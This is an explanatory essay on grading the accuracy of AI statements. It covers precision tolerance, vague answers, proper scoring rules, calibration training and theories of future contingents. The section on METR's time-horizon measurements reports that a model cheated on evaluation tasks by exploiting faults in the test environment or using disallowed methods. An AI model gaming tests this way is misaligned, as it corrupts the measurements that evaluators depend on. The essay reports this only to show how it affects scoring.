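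On a rival view, the context sets a standard of precision, and a sentence that meets the standard is true. One version, which *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* discusses, gives "9 o'clock" several meanings, including one that covers the whole period from 8:55 to 9:05. The paper treats Lasersohn's evidence against this version as strong. If "three o'clock" could mean a ten-minute period, people should be able to say "She arrived at three o'clock, but not until 3:02" without contradicting themselves, but the sentence sounds contradictory even when two minutes make no difference to anyone. Defenders of the context view can answer that mentioning the two minutes raises the standard of precision, so the first half of the sentence stops being true.

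The two views lead to different grades for the same statements. The first two examples below come from Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, and the grades in the table are for statements made in casual conversation.

| Statement | Facts | Lasersohn's view | Context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary was here by three." | She arrived at 3:02. | False, but close enough | True |
| "There were five hundred people at the rally." | There were 489. | False, but close enough | True |
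| "There were exactly five hundred people at the rally." | There were 489. | False | False |
| "The road is not straight." | It bends by one centimetre in a kilometre. | True | False |

The road example is a known difficulty for Lasersohn's account. A halo adds nearby cases to the literal meaning, so it can explain why people accept a sentence that is slightly false. It can't explain why they would reject "the road is not straight" when the road has only the slightest bend, since the sentence is then literally true. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory* proposes to solve this by revising the account and combining it with a competing theory. The example shows graders that literal truth can be too lenient a test as well as too strict, because a driver who heard "the road is not straight" would expect a bend she could see.

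Bolinger and Sandgren argue in *Strictly Speaking* that nobody has given a good reason to presume the strictest interpretation of a word, as some philosophers do when they conclude that most of its ordinary uses are false. People who say the fridge is empty mean that it has no food in it, not that it contains a vacuum. If they are right, a grader needs a reason to read a statement strictly, such as the word "exactly" or a use for which small errors matter.

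A grader doesn't have to choose between the theories if she asks whether the statement is close enough for the listener's purpose. She should decide how much error to allow before she sees the answers, as she should with literal and loose readings.

A fair judgment considers how precise a figure sounds as well as how close it is to the truth. Suppose a second chatbot says there were 487 people at the rally. That is wrong by two, while "five hundred" is wrong by eleven, but 487 is arguably the worse answer because it sounds like an actual count, and listeners assume a round number is rounded. A fair tolerance would therefore accept "five hundred" for any true count from 450 to 549, but accept 487 only if the true count was 487.

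Rounding can also change the answer to a question that depends on the figure. If a party wins 4.96% of the vote, "about 5%" is normally fine, but it is misleading if the user wants to know whether the party passed a 5% threshold for entering parliament.

### Scoring "around 2pm"

Evans and colleagues use "It will happen around 2pm" as an example of a statement whose accuracy score would not be a probability. They say it would represent "a fuzzier notion of accuracy" but don't provide a formula. A simple one makes the score fall evenly as the event gets further from 2:00:

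score = 1 − d/w, or 0 if d is greater than w

Here d is the number of minutes between 2:00 and the event, and w is the value of d at which the statement becomes useless to the listener. The values of w below are invented.

| Time of the event | Waiting at home for a plumber (w = 60) | Waiting at a stop for a bus (w = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 2:20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 3:00 | 0 | 0 |

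With a pass mark of 0.5, the statement is acceptable if the plumber arrives at 2:20, but not if the bus leaves then. The formula gives a bus that leaves at 1:55 the same score as one that leaves at 2:05, even though a passenger who turns up at 2:00 would miss the first and catch the second. The grader could correct this by using a smaller w for events before 2:00. She should also use a smaller w for "at 2pm" than for "around 2pm", because otherwise a system gets no credit for honestly saying "around".

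A chatbot could avoid the problem by saying "between 1:30 and 2:30", which is simply true or false once the plumber arrives. It would be even less likely to be wrong if it said "between noon and midnight".

### Safe answers that say little

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster wrote about this choice in 1995 as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A vaguer answer is more likely to be right but rules out fewer possibilities. One way to measure informativeness is to take the probability of the claim for someone who knows only the question, and then take the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday, and every day of the year is equally likely:

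- "12 May" has a probability of 1/365, so it carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits of information.
- "Some time in May" has a probability of 31/365 and carries about 3.6 bits.
- "Some day of the year" has a probability of 1 and carries no information.

A grader who counts only errors will give the third answer a perfect mark every time.

Researchers have tried to use the trade-off deliberately, by making a model less specific only as far as its uncertainty requires. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme do this for short factual questions:

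1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group supplies the main answer.
3. Other answers join the main one, the most similar first, to form larger and larger sets.
4. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that covers the answers inside it and excludes those outside.
5. On questions with known answers, the researchers find how large a share of the 100 answers a claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

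The most specific answer to the question of where the singer Pepi Litman was born was "Kiev", which was wrong. The next most specific, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The claim became correct only when it was widened to a major centre of Ukraine.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, which consists of short questions with indisputable answers, and on questions that people had typed into Google. In both tests, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and the error rate stayed within the limit. On SimpleQA, the small model exceeded GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2%, but only by giving less specific answers. The limit applies to the average over many similar questions and doesn't guarantee any single answer.

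These results count even very vague answers as correct. The grading model is told to accept "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured informativeness separately, using a logarithm like the one above, and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Simply telling the small model to be vaguer worked less well, because the model easily slipped into giving answers with little content.

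A model trained to rewrite claims in one step produced some rewrites that contain almost no information. Asked for a confident version of the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals, it wrote that the number was a positive integer. For the claim that Tadashi Imai died in 1999, it first gave a date between the 1960s and 2000. At a higher level of confidence, it wrote that the date of his death was uncertain or not specifically known. That last rewrite is a new claim about what people know rather than a vaguer version of the original, and it is false if any reliable biography gives the date.

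In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set a target, such as that 90% of the facts in a biography must be correct. Their method removes doubtful facts instead of rewording them. To make training examples, they split a biography written by Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, into separate facts and asked the model whether each was true. They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence and deleted the facts with the lowest confidence until the rest met the target. They then trained the model on the shortened biographies and tested it by having it write biographies of 183 other people. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each target.

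| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the request | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Training helped, but the model still missed the 80% target more than four times in five. It did best when the user asked for complete accuracy, perhaps because it then left out nearly everything it doubted. Merely stating a target did not help. When a biography meets the 80% target, readers still can't tell which fifth of it is wrong, whereas a claim like "a major centre of Ukraine" can be reliable on its own.

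A grader can keep uninformative answers from scoring best by reporting informativeness next to the error rate, as both papers do. She can also set a minimum level of informativeness. If the user asked for a city, "somewhere in Ukraine" is true but doesn't answer the question, and the score sheet should record both facts.

### Automated judges and rounding

Language models that act as graders can be much stricter about rounding than people. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had one model write claims from OECD statistics and let it round the figures so the sentences would sound natural. Two models then judged each claim against the data. One, Llama 3.3, often marked a claim false if it contained any rounding, so the researchers changed its instructions to allow minor differences.

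The second judge, Qwen3, marked about 5,500 of some 104,000 claims false, and Devasier and colleagues found that most of these verdicts were also due to minor rounding. With its new instructions, Llama 3.3 marked about 4,700 of the same claims true. The researchers kept only claims that both judges accepted, so they probably threw away thousands of correct statements.

A numerical tolerance would have been easy to set here. Devasier and colleagues made their false claims about values by multiplying the true figure by factors such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2, so a rule allowing errors of up to 2% would have accepted ordinary rounding and rejected all of those claims. The word "minor" sets no numerical limit, so each model has to apply its own.

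The choice of limit can greatly change a result. In another test, Devasier and colleagues hid the figure in each claim and asked a smaller Qwen3 model to supply it from memory. The model gave the exact figure for 2.0% of claims. When they accepted anything from 80% to 125% of the true value, the share rose to 14.9%. When they accepted anything from half to double the true value, it rose to 36.1%. All three percentages come from the same answers, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which limit was used.

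### One model, three figures

How researchers count can matter far more than how they round. METR, which tests advanced AI models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR calculated the result in three ways, each counting the cheating attempts differently.

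| How METR counted a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data on several long tasks, which were already scarce. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

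Rounding 11.3 hours to "about 11 hours" changes the figure by less than 3%, while the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. The evidence doesn't support the decimal place in 11.3, because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

A report of a time horizon also has to name the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1, so older figures are not strictly comparable. The subject of the tasks matters even more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its own tasks, which are mostly software and research.

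A chatbot could accurately report the result as follows: "On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks, counting cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. The hours refer to how long a human expert would need for the tasks. The 95% interval was 5 to 40 hours, and METR did not consider the estimate robust." A grader can check this against METR's post without knowing how capable the model is.

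Shorter versions are harder to grade:

- **"GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours."** The sentence leaves out the counting rule, much as the sentence about the minimum age for buying alcohol left out the country. A grader could reasonably assume METR's standard rule and the 50% success rate, and mark the statement incomplete.
- **"GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of over 270 hours."** This fails on the standard rule. It is an accurate report of METR's calculation only if the chatbot adds that cheating counted as success.
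- **"GPT-5.6 Sol can work alone for 11 hours."** METR's figure doesn't support this, because it measures the human expert's time and a model may take much more or less.
- **"GPT-5.6 Sol has a shorter time horizon than Claude Mythos Preview."** METR had put the time horizon of Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Since the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, the grader should give no verdict.

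METR was willing to make a less specific comparison, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

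## Whether a claim about the future is true when it is made

Unlike METR's figures, which describe tests that have already taken place, "The bill will pass next year" describes a future vote, so a grader may wonder whether the claim is true or false yet. Philosophers usually discuss this question with an older example. If a system says on Monday, "There will be a sea battle on Wednesday", and there is one, was the statement already true on Monday?

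Most people would probably say that a claim about the future can be true when it is made. But Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione* 9, set out an argument that if such claims are already true, nobody can do anything about the future.

### The sea-battle argument

Applied to this example, the argument runs:

1. On Monday, either it is already true that there will be a battle on Wednesday, or it is already true that there will not.
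2. Suppose it is already true that there will be one. Then it was also true ten thousand years ago, whether or not anybody said so.
3. Nobody can now change what was true ten thousand years ago.
4. If it was true that there would be a battle on Wednesday, then there is a battle on Wednesday.
5. So nobody can now prevent the battle.
6. By the same reasoning, if it is already true that there will be no battle, nobody can now bring one about.

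Whatever happens on Wednesday is therefore unavoidable on Monday, and it is pointless for the admirals to deliberate about it. Aristotle moves directly from "it was always true" to "it could not fail to happen", without stating the assumption in step 3, which philosophers call the necessity of the past.

Aristotle rejected the conclusion because deliberation and action plainly affect what happens. A cloak may wear out before anyone cuts it up, but someone could have cut it up. He held that a battle must either take place or not, but that neither outcome is necessary by itself. On the traditional interpretation, which Byrd (2010) describes in *The Necessity of Tomorrow's Sea Battle*, he accepted that the argument was valid and gave up the assumption that every statement about the future is already true or false.

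Later replies mostly reject step 1 or step 3. They differ only over events that the present and the laws of nature leave undetermined. If the battle were already inevitable on Monday, a grader could call the statement true under all five positions below.

### One actual future

Ockhamists, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, think that many things could happen on Wednesday but only one of them will. If we draw the possible futures as branches, one route through them is the actual future. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, who reject this view, called that route the "thin red line". Ockhamists think that if this route includes a battle, the statement is true on Monday, although nobody can check it until Wednesday.

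An Ockhamist rejects step 3. Whether it was true ten thousand years ago that there would be a battle on Wednesday depends on what happens on Wednesday, even though it sounds like a fact about the distant past. If the admirals make peace on Tuesday, then it never was true that there would be a battle, so they haven't changed an old truth.

The reasoning may also be mistaken. *Was Łukasiewicz Wrong?* (Kachi, 1996) discusses the logician Susan Haack's charge that arguments like this one confuse "necessarily, if the prediction is true, the battle happens" with "if the prediction is true, the battle necessarily happens." The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Similarly, it is necessary that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but a bachelor could still have married.

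MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, objects that a thin red line leaves no real alternatives. Someone who could see the whole diagram would know that history won't follow the unmarked branches, so those branches are "possible" only in the sense that we don't know which branch is marked. Todd, in *Future Contingents are all False!*, isn't an Ockhamist either, but he finds this argument weak because it shows only that the unmarked futures won't happen, and MacFarlane needs to show that they can't.

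It is harder to say what makes one future the actual one on Monday. Bigg and Miller's *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false* summarises Todd's argument that nothing does. If future things don't exist, then only the present and the laws of nature could make a claim about the future true, and these leave it open whether there will be a battle. An Ockhamist who thinks the future is as real as the present can deny that future things don't exist. According to Todd, an Ockhamist who accepts this premise has to say that one future is the actual one and that nothing further explains why.

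### A third truth value

Jan Łukasiewicz accepted the step from truth to necessity. His example was the claim that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. If that were true now, he wrote, "my future presence in Warsaw would have to be necessary". If it were false now, his presence would be impossible. He concluded that the claim was neither true nor false, so he rejected step 1.

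Simons (2014), in *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*, traces the idea of a third truth value to two talks Łukasiewicz gave in June 1920. To 1 for true and 0 for false, he added ½ for "possible". He wanted to defend human freedom. Two years earlier he had declared "a spiritual war" on everything that restricts creative activity, and he came to see the two-valued logic of Aristotle's followers as one of those restrictions.

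His rules for "not" and "or" match the usual ones for degrees of truth, so "There will be a battle or there will not be a battle" has value ½ on Monday, even though nobody needs to wait until Wednesday to accept it. MacFarlane, drawing on the logician Arthur Prior, argues that no change to the tables could fix this, because the value a table gives a sentence depends only on the values of its parts. If a storm on Wednesday is also undetermined, any table has to give "There will be a battle or there will not be a storm" the same value as the first sentence, although it could turn out false. The same limitation led Edgington to give up such rules.

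His rule for "if" causes a different problem. As Restall points out, a statement that is true in this system can later become false. The rule makes a conditional wholly true when both parts have value ½, so "If there is a battle on Wednesday, there will be a storm on Wednesday" is true on Monday, when both events are still unsettled. If the fleets then fight under a clear sky, the conditional becomes false.

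Kachi proposes giving such conditionals the value ½ as well. He would also accept that "there will or will not be a battle" isn't always true, because it can at least never become false. His proposal fixes the problem with the conditionals, but the sentences about the battle and the storm still get the same value.

### True on every possible future

In 1970 Richmond Thomason applied the supervaluationist method for vague words to time, with possible futures in place of the ways a word could be made precise. A statement is true on Monday if it is true on every future still possible then, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic* (Thomason 2007) explains that such theories rest on the idea that, where the future is open, what is true at a moment can depend only on what has happened up to then.

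On this account, "There will be a sea battle on Wednesday" is neither true nor false on Monday, because some possible futures contain a battle and others don't. "There will or will not be a battle" is true, because every possible future either contains a battle or doesn't. Restall notes that truths also persist, because possible futures drop out as time passes and none are added. Whatever is true in all of them on Monday is still true in all that remain on Thursday.

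MacFarlane's main objection to Thomason's theory is that it conflicts with how we judge predictions afterwards. In his version of the story, Jake predicts a sea battle for the next day. During the battle, Sally tells him that his prediction turned out to be true. Her reasoning seems sound, since he said there would be a battle and there is one. But on Thomason's theory, his statement was neither true nor false when he made it, and philosophers usually assume that a statement cannot acquire a truth value later.

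A supervaluationist can agree with most of what Sally wants to say. Once the battle has begun, every history that is still possible includes it, so "there was going to be a battle" is now true on all of them. The supervaluationist rejects only the further claim that Jake's statement was already true when he made it.

### All such claims are false

Todd thinks that both the statement and "There will not be a sea battle on Wednesday" were false on Monday. He compares them with "The present King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell took that sentence to mean that France has a king and that he is bald, which makes it false because there is no king. "The present King of France is not bald" is false for the same reason. On Todd's analysis, "there will be a battle" means that there is a single actual future and that it contains a battle. If the future is open, there is not yet a single actual future,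 so the statement is false whatever happens on Wednesday.

On its own, this would make every claim about the future false, including the claim that two and two will be four. Todd therefore adds that a claim is also true if it holds in every possible future, so predictions of events that are already inevitable are still true.

Aristotle had already considered a view like this and dismissed it, because it makes the affirmation false without making the negation true. Todd replies that the real negation of "there will be a battle" is "it is not the case that there will be a battle", rather than "there will not be a battle". The real negation is true on Monday because it denies only that an actual future with a battle exists. So he can keep the rule that every claim is true or false. He has to call "there will or will not be a battle" false, but he thinks it sounds undeniable only because we take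 an actual future for granted. In his later book *The Open Future*, Todd also draws on what linguists call neg-raising. When someone says "I don't think she will come", we usually hear "I think she won't come", and we may likewise hear "it is not the case that there will be a battle" as "there will not be a battle".

Charles Hartshorne and Prior had reached the same verdicts earlier by taking "will" to mean "is now determined to". Prior himself saw a problem with this reading. Suppose you bet that the racehorse Phar Lap will win, and he does. The bookmaker refuses to pay, because the win was not inevitable when you placed the bet and so what you said was false. Prior admitted that he would feel cheated. Todd's theory gives "will" a more ordinary meaning, but it also implies that your statement was false when you placed the bet. Todd could answer that a bet pays out on the result of the race,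 whether or not your statement was true when you made it. That would explain why the bookmaker should pay, but not why you would naturally say "I was right".

### Truth relative to the time of assessment

MacFarlane wants to keep both the idea that nothing on Monday favours either outcome and Sally's judgment in the middle of the battle. These conflict only if a statement has the same truth value no matter who assesses it or when, and he rejects that assumption. On his account, we assess a prediction by looking at the possible futures that pass through both the moment it was made and the moment we assess it. When we assess Monday's statement on Monday, these include futures with and without a battle, so it is neither true nor false. When we assess it on Thursday, only futures with Wednesday's battle remain, so it is true.

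The philosopher Gareth Evans had argued that this kind of theory can't explain what speakers are trying to do. If a statement is correct at some times and not at others, a speaker who wants to be correct doesn't know what to aim for. She could try to be correct at as many times as possible, but that aim, like any other, would provide a single standard for judging the statement permanently.

MacFarlane replies that people can play a game that has no single way of winning. When several children play rock, paper, scissors, one child's rock beats another's scissors and loses to a third child's paper. He also denies that assertion is mainly an attempt to say something true. On his account, someone who asserts a sentence commits to giving adequate reasons for it when challenged, or withdrawing it. Jake might struggle to meet a challenge on the day he speaks, but a day later he can point to the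 ships.

### The same statement on Monday and Thursday

The table covers a case in which the battle was undetermined on Monday and took place on Wednesday. The entries in the Thursday column are grades for the statement made on Monday. Everyone agrees that a new statement on Thursday, "There was a battle yesterday", would be true.

| Position | Grade given on Monday | Grade given on Thursday | "There will or will not be a battle", on Monday |
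|---|---|---|---|
| One actual future (Ockhamists) | True, but nobody can know it | True | True |
| Third truth value (Łukasiewicz) | ½ | ½ when made | ½ |
| True on every possible future (Thomason) | Neither true nor false | Neither when made | True |
| All false (Todd) | False | False when made | False |
| Relative to the time of assessment (MacFarlane) | Neither true nor false | True | True |

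If the fleets had stayed in port, the Ockhamist's grade would have been "false" on both days, and MacFarlane's would have been "false" on Thursday. The other grades would have been the same. On those three views, then, the statement's truth value on Monday doesn't distinguish a system that predicted the battle from one that predicted peace.

### How a prediction can have been right

In another paper, MacFarlane gives an everyday example of the puzzle. Ten days ago he said it would be sunny today, and it is. He asks how he can have been right if today was rainy in some of the futures that were possible when he spoke.

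The puzzle does not arise for an Ockhamist, and MacFarlane designed his theory to solve it. Defenders of the other three views can say that calling a prediction right means only that things have turned out as it described. That is enough to settle a bet or score a forecast, but it gives up the idea that the forecast was already true when it was made.

Retro-closure is the principle that whatever happens was going to happen. Todd and Brian Rabern argued that it causes trouble for anyone who also believes in an open future. If the future is open, it may not yet be true on Monday that there will be a battle, so a being who knows every truth that day doesn't believe there will be one. If the battle happens on Thursday, retro-closure implies that on Monday it was going to happen, so the being must have believed it then, which is a contradiction. De Florio and Frigerio (2023) avoid the contradiction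 with a theory that, somewhat like MacFarlane's, separates the time at which a claim is evaluated from the perspective of the evaluation. On this theory, the claim that she knew everything on Monday must also be evaluated from a perspective.

### Giving a probability to a claim that isn't true yet

Suppose a system gives the battle a 70% probability. By the equivalence schema, "there will be a battle" is true if and only if there will be a battle, so presumably the statement should have a 70% probability of being true. But if claims about an undetermined future are never true when made, that probability should seemingly be 0. On Todd's view, "there will not be a battle" should get 0 too, although the two probabilities ought to add up to 100%. Todd mentions a 2010 exchange between Alexander Pruss and Alan Rhoda over whether views like his can make sense of probability.

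Ockhamists can say that there is a 70% chance that the actual future contains a battle. The others do better to attach the number to the event, so that the possible futures with a battle share 70% of the total chance. Calling 70% the chance that the statement *will turn out* true doesn't help them much, because that is another claim about an undetermined future. Attaching the number to the event makes sense of the forecast and of bets on it, but has the drawback of separating the probability of a battle from the probability that the sentence is now true.

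Łukasiewicz's ½ does not mean a 50% chance either. He later preferred a system with infinitely many values between 0 and 1 and hoped to connect it with probability. According to Simons, he had learned by 1935 at the latest, from an article by Alfred Tarski, that the values could not simply be treated as probabilities. Truth tables again ignore connections between events, such as storms keeping fleets in port.

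### A wrong prediction and a bad predictor

Suppose that on Monday two fleets are sailing towards the same strait with orders to fight, and a system that has read the dispatches predicts a battle. On Tuesday night a storm that no forecaster expected scatters the ships. The prediction turned out wrong, but the system made no mistake in offering it. Another system predicted no battle, but it chose its answer at random, so it deserves no credit for turning out right.

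Kachi notes that Gilbert Ryle stressed the difference between true statements about the future and lucky guesses, and suggests distinguishing them by whether the event was already determined. That test would put the careful reader of dispatches and the random guesser in the same class, since neither outcome was determined on Monday. The predictor's reasons seem to be a better test.

MacFarlane's account of assertion does that, and it also shows how a predictor can be at fault later. If both fleets turn for home on Tuesday morning and the system still defends its prediction, it is at fault for not withdrawing a claim it can no longer support. But the account is too strict when applied to Monday. MacFarlane says that if someone proves to Jake that the battle isn't yet settled, Jake has to withdraw his prediction. By that rule, a weather forecaster would have to withdraw "It will rain tomorrow"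 as soon as anyone showed that rain was not inevitable, even though she never said it was. It is fairer to ask whether the evidence available on Monday justified the system's confidence.

An evaluator of an AI system should therefore grade the system's reasons and the truth of its prediction at different times. She can judge the reasons on Monday, and preferably before Wednesday, because it's hard to be fair to a sensible forecast once everyone knows it failed. She should enter "no verdict" for the prediction's truth until the result is in, and then mark it by what happened. To write "neither true nor false" on Monday, she would need to know that the battle was physically undetermined, which she probably can't know. If she adopted Todd's view and marked every such prediction false, she couldn't reward the systems that foresaw what happened.

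Some statements that sound like predictions are partly about the present. Todd quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who distinguished saying only that Wednesday is a sea-battle day from also saying that things today are already heading for one. "There is bound to be a battle on Wednesday" is the second kind of claim. If the admirals could still have made peace on Monday, the claim was false that day, and a grader should mark it false on Thursday even though the battle took place.

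## Scoring forecasts and deciding how they came out

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a system forecasts a 70% chance of a sea battle on Wednesday. If the fleets stay in port, the forecast isn't refuted, because anyone who gives many events a 70% chance should expect about three in ten of them not to happen. Nor would a battle show that the system should have given a higher probability.

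A grader can still test the system's forecasts as a group. She takes every event the system gave a 70% chance and calculates what share of them happened. The closer that share is to 70%, the better the system's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question supplies only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If a perfectly calibrated system gave 100 unrelated events a 70% chance each, usually between 61 and 79 of them would happen, so a count of 60 would be some evidence that a system is poorly calibrated. With 20 events, the usual range is 10 to 18, so a count of 12, which is also 60%, would be very little evidence.

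Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Bosse and colleagues built a set of 1,499 questions about late 2025, such as whether a British sentencing bill would become law by the end of the year. About 29% of the events happened. A program that answered "29%" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

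### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Graders therefore score each forecast separately and average the results. Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores are:

Brier score = (q − a)²

logarithmic score = −ln q if the event happens, or −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better for both. A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If 70% is the right probability, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table shows the expected scores for other forecasts of the same event.

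| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Both scores are best at 70%. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster always expects the best score by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why this holds. If the event has probability p, the expected score is:

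p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is 0 when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so she does best by saying p.

Some rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose a grader penalizes a forecast by the distance between q and the outcome. On the 70% event, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who says 100% expects only 0.30. A forecaster who wants the lowest penalty would therefore exaggerate.

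Because of the p(1 − p) term, it is also harder to score well on some questions than on others. A system that forecasts only near-certain events, such as sunrises, can have an excellent Brier score, so graders should compare systems on the same questions.

Bosse and colleagues split the average Brier score into three parts: calibration error, minus the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, plus a constant that depends on how often events happen. For their questions the constant is about 0.207, the same score a program would get by always predicting 29%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 0.134. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but scored worse overall, 0.155 against 0.149, because it was worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

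Small differences in score are hard to establish. When Bosse and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro extra research on 500 of the questions, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. In about one in eighteen of the random samples they drew from these results, the extra research did not improve the score.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can use a proper score in training as well as in grading. They usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model then loses nothing by guessing, since "I don't know" also gets 0 and a lucky guess gets 1.

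Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong.

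If the developers used the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding c removes that incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². That is 0.49 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, 0.36 for one that is 60% likely, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

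The logarithmic score would not work here, although it is proper. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with the Brier score and can be adapted to other proper scores whose penalties are limited.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. The training set had 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size, where 0 is perfect.

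| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six unfamiliar test sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while RLCR improved it. MIT's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by "up to 90 percent". That is correct for familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones the reduction was a little over half. The announcement also says that accuracy did not suffer, which is nearly right. When Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics instead, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% with ordinary training.

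The reward seems to matter more than the instructions. Asking the ordinarily trained model to answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even after RLCR, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. The experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show how well the method would work for future events.

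### Replacing a vague question with a decidable one

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision resolution, and they write criteria for it in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It suggests asking instead what score the United States will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The site compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to be scored according to the written text.

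A harder case is the question posted by Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, concedes that "artificial general intelligence" is difficult to define precisely. It asks instead when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell chatbots from people
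- score at least 90% on Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be "unified", which excludes a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote.

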